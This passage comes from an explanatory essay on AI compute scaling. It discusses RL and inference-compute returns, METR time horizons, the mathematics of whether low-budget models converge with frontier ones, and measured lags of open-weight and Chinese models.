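Here R(C) is the share of problems that the model solves after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches as RL compute grows. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 9% of its gain at a tenth of C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times.

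The straight lines on OpenAI's charts would be the steep middle of such a curve, as Ord supposed. Further up the curve, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to C^(−B), the same kind of power law that describes loss in pre-training. Developers want to know how high the ceiling A is and whether they can predict it from early results.

For good methods, early results can predict what more compute will achieve. A curve fitted to the first half of the largest run closely predicted the second half. A larger model, built from 16 specialist parts, also stayed close to its predicted curve. Some methods that did well on small budgets had low performance ceilings, so a developer that can afford only small experiments may choose the wrong method.

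The ceiling, the score that no amount of extra compute would take the model past, depended a great deal on the method. One fix raised it from 52% to 61% by making the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precise, which removed small mismatches between the software that writes the attempts and the software that learns from them. Several other popular techniques barely moved the ceiling and only changed how fast the model approached it. ScaleRL, the newer method to which Epoch AI referred, combined the best choices.

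These runs are tiny by frontier standards. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, which use 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour. The formula also assumes a fixed model and set of problems, while developers keep changing both. If a frontier run levels off, the developer can switch to a better base model or harder problems, which starts a new curve with a new ceiling.

### What pre-training adds to RL

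It is hard to measure how much a better base model helps when the models are large, because repeating both pre-training and post-training dozens of times is too expensive. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then ran RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move of its solution was right.

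For a given amount of RL compute, models with a lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles afterward. Ranking the models by loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by results, with a correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. Models that had seen more games in pre-training also improved more with each tenfold increase in RL compute. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern when RL was started from 14 different stages of its pre-training.

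RL and pre-training are therefore poor substitutes for each other. On a small compute budget, it was best to use almost all the compute for pre-training, because RL achieved little with a weak base model. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A developer that is behind in pre-training can't expect to catch up by doing more RL, since it would gain less from each unit of RL compute. If the result holds for frontier models, which are vastly larger, the shift toward post-training does not make a lead in pre-training compute any less useful.

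Shen and colleagues also found that RL made models much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first try. For all but the smallest models, it did little to raise the chance that at least one of 16 tries would succeed. On easy puzzles, it mostly reinforced good moves that the model already tended to choose. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of a good move that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced bad moves. Part of RL's benefit is therefore greater reliability on problems that the model could already solve occasionally, which is valuable to anyone who can't check 16 answers.

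### Where longer reasoning stops helping

Ord's hundredfold increase in inference compute came from tests on which longer reasoning works well. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how general the effect is. The researchers, mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave frontier models far more tokens than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers to each problem. The last column of the table shows the average gains, converted to points per tenfold increase in tokens.

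| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |

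The conversion matters for TerminalBench because the models gained 1.3 points with only about 1.4 times as many tokens as usual. All six were still improving when they reached the limit, so the small gain doesn't indicate a plateau. All ten models that tried a set of hacking challenges, with up to 50 million tokens each, were also still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models gained almost nothing from more than 600 times as many tokens. This is probably because thinking for longer doesn't supply a medical fact that a model never learned, while in hacking or programming it can keep trying things and see what happens.

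All of these slopes are far below the 30 points per tenfold step on OpenAI's chart. Models had already done a lot of reasoning at the usual limits, so they had already made most of the easy gains. Even these slopes overstate the gains, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of a model's submissions was right. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback nearly doubled the gain, from 8.3 to 15.5 points. The averages also hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

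Newer models made better use of the extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving up to much higher token limits. The newer models were also more consistent and solved problems that older ones never solved. Better training therefore makes inference compute more valuable, so a large stock of chips becomes more useful as models improve, at least for work in which the model can test its own answers.

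### The slowdown that forecasters expected

Ord's forecast allowed for a jump or two after November 2025, so a good year for AI does not refute it. His wider worry was that developers were losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence. That worry rested partly on the belief that pre-training had stalled, which OpenAI's loss figures no longer support because they fell steeply from February 2026.

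METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours.

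That is faster than the older trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that at the 2019 to 2025 pace, the horizon would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, her median forecast was 24 hours. Seven weeks later she called that forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours. Her January forecast now looks about right, although METR has changed its tasks since then.

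Researchers who have reanalyzed METR's data trust the trend more than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them 30. Models could therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, because models had already passed this range by then.

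Progress is fastest where RL works best. Epoch AI found that improvement had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's update included some such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

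Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the usual charts greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He extrapolated from benchmark scores to a time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, at an 80% success rate. In internal data released by OpenAI and Google, the figure for real work was about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap shrinks to a factor of 33 to 41 when Naam compares the same models, and his benchmark figure is not a METR measurement. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss, and compute spent on RL has improved models much more at well-defined tasks than at the messier assignments that fill most working days.

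### How much of the progress is due to compute?

When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. The odds of a correct answer had risen about 33-fold, or five doublings. At the rates on OpenAI's charts, a gain of this size would take roughly 100,000 times more RL compute or 300 times more inference compute.

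Longer reasoning can't explain most of the rise, since McFadyen and colleagues gained only about 12 points on this test from nearly 80 times as many tokens. RL alone is also an unlikely explanation, because a 100,000-fold increase would have incurred the costs that Ord describes. Some of the rise must come from tools, better pre-training, and better methods and data. This is only a rough guide, because the rates come from a math competition and may not apply to an exam that covers everything from ancient languages to physics.

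In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected the scores of thousands of mostly open-weight models and estimated the best score developers were getting from a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, including a broad exam of knowledge, that score stayed nearly constant from one period to the next, so a developer who wanted a better score had to use more compute. In mathematics, the best score for the same amount of pre-training compute kept rising.

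The rise in mathematics scores shouldn't be credited entirely to better methods, because Zhang and colleagues count only pre-training compute. A developer who spent heavily on RL would therefore appear to have found a better algorithm. Still, base models were already close to the best attainable score on the knowledge exam and far below it in mathematics, so post-training evidently adds little knowledge but a lot of problem-solving skill.

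Nobody outside the leading developers can say how much of the gains of 2026 came from RL compute and how much from methods and data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI now helps with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

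Finding better methods also depends partly on compute. The precision fix that raised the ceiling in the Meta experiments takes almost no effort to copy, but the researchers needed hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours to learn which changes raise the ceiling and which only look good in small tests. Once they published the recipe, any developer could use it. A country with few chips benefits from such discoveries when they become public, but Anthropic's redactions suggest that the most valuable ones may stay secret.

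## Will models built on small budgets converge with the best ones?

Models built on small budgets will eventually catch up with the best ones on any measure with a ceiling, such as an exam score. The scaling law that implies this also implies that the best-funded developers can stay ahead, and even extend their lead, on most measures without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete.

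A developer whose budget never grows can still build a better model every year, because chips get cheaper and anyone can use published methods. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues worked out whether such a developer could catch up with a rival whose budget keeps multiplying. "Meek" is their word for models trained or run on little money.

### A fixed budget against a growing one

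Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. Every year, better chips give them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make each FLOP 2.8 times as effective. One developer keeps spending $1,000, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year. Gundlach and colleagues got this figure by dividing the fivefold yearly growth in training compute by the 1.4-fold improvement in chips.

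Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The small developer's effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year, and the large developer's by 3.92 × 3.57, or about 14. Putting both into the scaling law gives the gap in loss after t years:

gap = A · (3.92^t · C₀)^(−α) − A · (14^t · C₀)^(−α)

Here C₀ is the starting 10^20 FLOP. The loss that nobody can remove, L₀, is the same for both developers and cancels out. With A = 1070 and α = 0.155, the formula becomes

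gap = 0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t)

The small developer's reducible loss falls by 19% a year and the large developer's by 34%. The gap between them is zero at the start, when their budgets are equal. It then widens, but eventually shrinks back toward zero as both developers run out of loss to remove.

The gap peaks at the moment when both losses are falling by the same absolute amount. The large developer's continuous rate of decline is ln(14) / ln(3.92) = 1.93 times the small developer's, so the absolute declines are equal once the small developer has 1.93 times as much reducible loss. That ratio grows as 3.57^(αt), which gives the time of the peak:

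t = ln(1.93) / (α · ln 3.57) = 0.658 / 0.197 ≈ 3.3 years

| Years | Large developer's budget | Reducible loss, small developer | Reducible loss, large developer | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 | 1.9 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.0123 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 |

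Gundlach and colleagues set year zero at 2017, when $1,000 was still a state-of-the-art training budget. If the small developer instead spends the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, the peak falls in the early to mid-2020s. The timing also depends heavily on the exponent. With the 2020 value of 0.057, the gap would take about nine years to peak.

The last row can't happen, since $110 trillion is roughly what the whole world economy produces in a year. If the large developer's budget stopped growing after ten years, the gap in year twenty would still be 0.011, only slightly less than 0.012, but the ratio would stay at 7 instead of rising to 52.

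### How small is a gap of 0.01?

Gundlach and colleagues also asked how much text an ideal judge would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts text better. The expected number of tokens is 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. The judge would need 13 tokens when the gap peaks, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. They take this rise as a sign that the models are becoming indistinguishable. But 220 tokens is only a long paragraph, and a model that is detectably worse within a paragraph could still do much worse over a month-long project.

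They then converted loss into scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The gap in scores opens and closes in much the same way, though it stays open longer if a task requires several right answers in a row. Their conversion caps scores at about 80%, because no model in their data had scored higher. With that cap, no model could complete more than a third of the tasks that need five right answers. The cap is a result of the data's age, and it makes the models look more alike in the long run than they would be.

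Convergence is faster for people who only want to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues considered a user who can pay one cent per million tokens, and assumed that falling prices would let this user run a model nine times as large every year. Since the compute needed to train a model well rises with the square of its size, this is like an 81-fold yearly increase in training compute, before counting any better training methods. The large developer's yearly increase is only 14-fold, so the user can soon run the best model in existence.

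This version depends on somebody training that best model and letting others run it at close to cost. It is also based on the price per token, while a reasoning model may write thirty times as many tokens to answer the same question. Prices gave it some support in 2025, when models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come close to the best ones on a harder version of the exam. The evidence on training budgets was inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues had to use parameter count as a proxy for compute, and by that measure the gap was constant or growing.

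Lynch, one of the three authors, told MIT Sloan that the largest models would not stay significantly more powerful for long. A shrinking gap in loss isn't enough to support that claim, because the ratio in the last column of the table grows as the gap shrinks.

### The same lead measured by task length

Running the earlier calculation for long answers in reverse gives the length of task that a model can handle. With independent errors, a model that gets each of n steps wrong with probability ε completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate q and solving for n gives

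n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε

For a success rate of 50%, the longest task a model can handle is about 0.69 / ε steps, where ε is the fraction of steps it gets wrong. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong can handle tasks of 69 steps, and one that gets 0.1% wrong can handle 693. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can handle, however low the error rate already was.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to explain why progress can look slow on short questions and fast on long tasks. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, the length of task it can complete half the time doubles at each stage, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 percentage points, and the last requires 4.

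If the error per step is proportional to reducible loss, the ratio in the table is also the ratio between the lengths of task that the two developers' models can handle. If both developers start with a model that can do one-hour tasks, then after ten years the small developer's model can do 8-hour tasks and the large developer's can do 60-hour tasks. After twenty years, the small developer's model can do 69-hour tasks and the large developer's can do tasks of about 3,600 hours. Over the second decade, the gap in loss falls by 86%, but the lead in task length grows from about 50 hours to about 3,500.

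The formula implies that the large developer's task length grows by about 50% a year, far slower than the roughly tenfold annual growth METR has measured. Besides lower pre-training loss, post-training and better tools make a model less likely to fail at a step. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy per step doesn't stay constant over a long task and that models may correct their own mistakes. The general point doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because any measure that varies inversely with error can keep growing as the error approaches zero.

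### Which measures converge

Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes all three authors of the *Meek Models* paper, turned this into a general rule in 2026. They considered any measure of performance P(C) that is smooth and never falls as effective compute C rises. The small developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a every year and the large developer's by a bigger factor, b. They call a measure "meek" if, for every such a and b above 1, the difference

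P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀)

shrinks to zero as t grows. They call any other measure "mighty".

On any measure with a ceiling, models built on small budgets eventually converge with the best ones. The small developer's effective compute grows without limit, so its score gets arbitrarily close to the highest level that more compute can achieve. The large developer approaches that level sooner but can't exceed it.

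A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The first logarithm turns b^t · C₀ into t · log b + log C₀, which rises in a straight line over time. The small developer's line is less steep, and the ratio between the two lines approaches log b / log a. The second logarithm turns that ratio into a difference, which approaches 0.66 for growth factors of 14 and 3.92. If a measure grew like log log C, the gap would therefore approach a constant instead of closing. The proof requires the measure's growth to settle into a regular pattern, which rules out some odd mathematical cases.

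Very few measures in use grow that slowly without a ceiling. Between 10^20 and 10^40 FLOP, log log C rises only from 3.8 to 4.5. In practice, whether the models converge usually depends on whether the measure has a ceiling, though a measure can also level off when its definition sets no limit. Fogelson and colleagues cite playing strength in board games, which eventually stops rising as a program gets more computing time.

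The rule applies to rivals whose compute grows at different rates. If two countries' compute instead grew equally fast, the ratio between them would stay fixed, and the same reasoning with one logarithm fewer would put the dividing line at log C. This is why a fixed ratio gives a constant lead on Epoch AI's capability index. If the leading country always put seven times as much compute into its best model as its rival did, roughly the American advantage over China in total compute, the scaling law alone would let that model do tasks 35% longer than the rival's model could, however much compute both used.

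### One ability, two measures

Many abilities can be measured either way.

| Ability | Measure with a ceiling | Measure without one |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Percentage correct | Nines of reliability |
| Working alone | Success rate on one-hour tasks | Longest task completed half the time |
| Playing chess | Win rate against a given opponent | Playing strength |

Reliability can be measured by the number of nines in a success rate, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Under the scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.155 nines, so one more nine takes nearly 3 million times the compute. In the worked example, the large developer gains a nine every 5.6 years and the small one every 11 years. The large developer's lead in nines therefore keeps growing even as both success rates approach 100%.

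Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI agents and could be using the same model on the same code. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, so a better model adds little once mistakes are rare. The second wants to hand over the longest possible job and gains from every improvement.

In chess, a program's strength can keep multiplying after its win rate has almost stopped rising. Under the standard model of playing strength, a player's odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' strengths, so a program with 99 times its opponent's strength wins 99% of games, and one with 999 times the strength wins 99.9%. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people at chess does not need a supercomputer.

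Even playing strength may have a limit, since there may be very little left to gain once players make almost no mistakes. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that the best chess programs never lose to humans but very often draw with each other. Tournament organizers make them start from unbalanced positions to find out which is better.

More broadly, the essay argues that no existing measure shows how much better one AI system is than another. Beating a rival in 99.9% of coding contests does not show that a model is a thousand times better at coding. Task length has the same problem, because progress from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be worth less than progress from one-month to two-month tasks. The mathematics can therefore show which measures converge, but someone still has to decide which measure reflects what a user needs. For an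 autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may be all that counts, while in scientific research a model that rarely succeeds could still be enormously valuable.

### How much progress reaches a small developer?

Convergence in the worked example depends on a small developer's effective compute growing 3.92-fold a year without extra spending. Most of that growth comes from better algorithms, whose 2.8-fold gain Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from hundreds of language models.

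Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects figures from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the clustering of several well-known estimates around three- or fourfold is misleading, because some of them describe the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one.

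Experiments on small budgets are more relevant to a developer with $1,000. Patel and Han found that better data and model designs together improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Combined with the 1.4-fold gain from chips, the improvement is 2.2-fold a year. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), got a similar result in practice. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in early 2026, so the cost fell about 2.5-fold a year. If the cost had fallen 3.92-fold a year, it would have been about $3 by early 2026.

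The next table repeats the worked example with these different rates, which include the gain from chips.

| Yearly growth without extra spending | Peak gap in loss | Gap after 10 years | Gap after 20 years | Ratio after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-fold for both (Epoch AI's best guess) | 0.12, after 2.0 years | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 7 |
| 3.92-fold for both (original) | 0.20, after 3.3 years | 0.09 | 0.01 | 7 |
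| 2.5-fold for both (Karpathy) | 0.26, after 4.4 years | 0.18 | 0.05 | 7 |
| 2.2-fold for the small developer, 3.92-fold for the large one | 0.36, after 4.2 years | 0.24 | 0.07 | 18 |

The gap eventually closes in every row, but at very different dates. With Karpathy's rate, the gap after ten years is still nearly as large as the original peak. The small developer does worse in the last row because it no longer benefits as much from new algorithms as its rival does.

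### Algorithms that help large runs more

Some evidence supports something like the last row. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, removing one innovation at a time to see how much compute each saved. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for innovations they couldn't test brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

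The researchers found much of the missing progress by comparing designs at several sizes. After 2017, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target for loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 implies a 352-fold saving. A better way of dividing compute between model size and data, which also matters more in large runs, reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the progress that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

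Growth in compute can therefore look like progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with a series of ever-larger Transformers that use a newer design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs trained on the same budget, but stays at about twofold when they are compared with ordinary Transformers. A small developer that already uses Transformers gets this doubling once, and then gains more from the design only as falling chip prices let it train larger models.

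Epoch AI notes that these results extrapolate from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 FLOP to budgets around a hundred thousand times larger or more. The experiments also left out improvements in data. Those probably explain more of the recent progress, since models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. If data is the main cause, a small developer that can get the data could do better than the Transformer results suggest.

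Fogelson and colleagues treat algorithms that favor large runs as equivalent to faster growth in the large developer's budget. Such algorithms delay convergence on measures with a ceiling but don't prevent it, and they make the large developer's lead grow faster on measures without one.

### Methods that stay secret

A small developer also can't use a method that its inventor keeps secret. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate shared progress from private advantages. They collected exam scores and training compute for 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They used a regression to estimate how much of each model's score was due to its compute, its release period and its developer, and attributed the remainder to the individual model.

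Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or slightly more than threefold a year, close to what the *Meek Models* paper assumed. All of that gain had occurred by the middle period of the data, from late 2023 to mid-2024, and the regression shows no shared progress after that. Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft got as much from each unit of compute as a typical small developer got from about 60, while DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. Some of these differences may come from training on material that resembles the exam, which would make a developer look more efficient than it is.

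The results favor convergence at modest levels of performance. The compute that major developers needed for a low score on the exam fell 50-fold in about two years, through both shared and private improvements. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of their data, supposedly used 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start. That figure is probably too high, because it relies on an outside estimate that makes GPT-4.5's training run eight times as large as the largest known run, Grok 4's. Even if GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, compute would still account for most of the improvement under their regression.

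Secrecy would have to be nearly complete to prevent convergence on measures with a ceiling. If no new algorithms reached the small developer, cheaper chips would still halve its reducible loss every 13 years, compared with a little over three years when algorithms are shared. Thirteen years is a very long time in AI, so the theorem would still hold but would be of little use to the small developer.

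Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can however help small developers catch up. Epoch AI describes an early example called DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. A small developer with access to a strong model's outputs can therefore get some benefit from methods it has never seen. The *Meek Models* comparison of training budgets leaves out distillation, so in this respect it underestimates how quickly small developers can catch up.

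### Learning beyond human text

The scaling law sets the same limit for all models trained to predict human writing. RL can teach models things that aren't in that writing, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that they don't know whether their argument holds for models trained with it.

The theorem about ceilings has a similar weakness, since it assumes that both developers are on the same curve. In the Meta experiments on RL, a developer without the precision fix would have approached a success rate of 52% however long it trained, while a rival with the fix would have approached 61%. The two can converge only if the first developer gets the better method as well as enough compute.

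Competition can also make a tiny difference valuable. Suppose a government awards a contract to whichever model scores highest. In year twenty of the worked example, the large developer's lead in loss is only 0.012, but the developer would win the contract every time if the test were exact. Fogelson and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover such contests, because the reward depends on both models' performance and not on one model's compute. If luck also affects the result, a small enough lead barely raises the chance of winning, so it is worth little.

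### Convergence can begin with years of divergence

The theorems describe what happens eventually. If the developers start out level, the gap between them on any measure with a ceiling has to open before it can close. Fogelson and colleagues used METR's data to estimate how this might look for software tasks. They compared a frontier developer, whose budget grows threefold a year, with one that matched GPT-4 in March 2023 but never increased its budget afterward. The fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55% of the frontier developer's speed, which is the ratio of the growth rates of their effective compute, ln(3.8) / ln(11.4).

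Their formula gives a success rate for a task of any length. The table shows when the gap between the two developers is widest. The last row extends the calculation to a task that takes a person a working week.

| Length of task for a skilled person | Widest gap in success rate | When |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10 points | Around the start of 2025 |
| 1 hour | 34 points | Autumn 2026 |
| 4 hours | 47 points | Around the start of 2028 |
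| 40 hours | 66 points | Spring 2030 |

Fogelson and colleagues call these stylized estimates rather than forecasts. They assume that the frontier's time horizon doubles every seven months, about half as fast as METR has recently measured. Faster progress would bring the peaks forward, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact dates. The fixed-budget developer eventually catches up on every task in the table, but the longer the task, the later the gap peaks and the wider it gets. At the start of 2030, the fixed-budget developer's models could do 8-hour tasks half the time and would be closing the gap on everything shorter. The frontier developer's models would be doing tasks of more than 300 hours.

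## How far behind are developers with less compute?

Developers with far less compute than the leading American labs are roughly three to seven months behind the best public models on broad measures of capability. They are probably further behind on tests whose questions are secret. Copying methods and training on the leaders' outputs make up for some of their shortage of compute, but probably not all of it.

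Most of the evidence comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't publish the weights. The comparison is imperfect because a company with plenty of compute can publish its weights too, but most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that have much less compute than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of these companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

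### One scale for many tests

No single test is useful for long enough to measure a lag over several years. New models get nearly everything right on old tests, and old models get nearly everything wrong on new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves this with a method from education, where examiners sometimes have to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a test is

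score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability exceeds difficulty. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores of many models on many tests. The units are arbitrary, so it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, points out that the calculation does not use release dates or compute. Any link between compute and ECI scores therefore comes from the test results.

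A gap of a few ECI points matters more on some tests than on others. Suppose an open-weight model scores 50% on each of two tests, and a closed model is 8 ECI points better. Given Epoch AI's slopes, the closed model should score about 65% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and about 84% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

### The measured lags

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been three months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2023, or about 7 ECI points. In May 2026, it put the lag since January at four months and 8 points.

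For the second estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. This test favors the open-weight model. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the scores and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag grew to six months.

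The 8-point gap also suggests a lag of more than four months. The top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The increase in the lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second over only five months, and a single good release can change the lag by weeks.

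A similar comparison by Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The gap was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release. This average is higher than the one for open-weight models partly because Western companies such as Meta made some of the best early open-weight models, while Chinese developers were further behind. Another reason is that this comparison used a stricter method, which treated two models as equal only if they were within one point of each other. Since mid-2024, the leading Chinese models and the leading open-weight models have mostly been the same ones.

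In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 on the ECI. Claude Fable 5, the top closed model, scored 162.5. A closed model had first exceeded Kimi K3's score in March, a little over four months earlier.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent estimate, based on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A lack of chips can't explain why Amazon's model was nearly twice as far behind as Moonshot's, because Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centers.

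Raschka's figures also show that the lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. A month later its score was the same, but the lag had grown by 29 days. Studies that measure the lag of open-weight models only on release days therefore measure it when it is smallest.

These lags are all backward-looking. They measure how long ago the best models were as good as the follower's are now. The forward-looking lag is how long a follower will take to match today's best models, and it can be longer. In Epoch AI's data, an open-weight model first passed GPT-5's score in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated that Chinese developers would need between 6.6 and 12.5 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April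 2026.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the main Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary estimate of its ECI score. Tasks for agents and short programming jobs, which are strengths of Kimi K3, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. An index of everyday usefulness therefore makes Chinese developers look closer to the frontier than they are in mathematics, though it may be the better guide for a company choosing a coding tool. The lag is also six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and about seven in working out furniture assembly from photographs.

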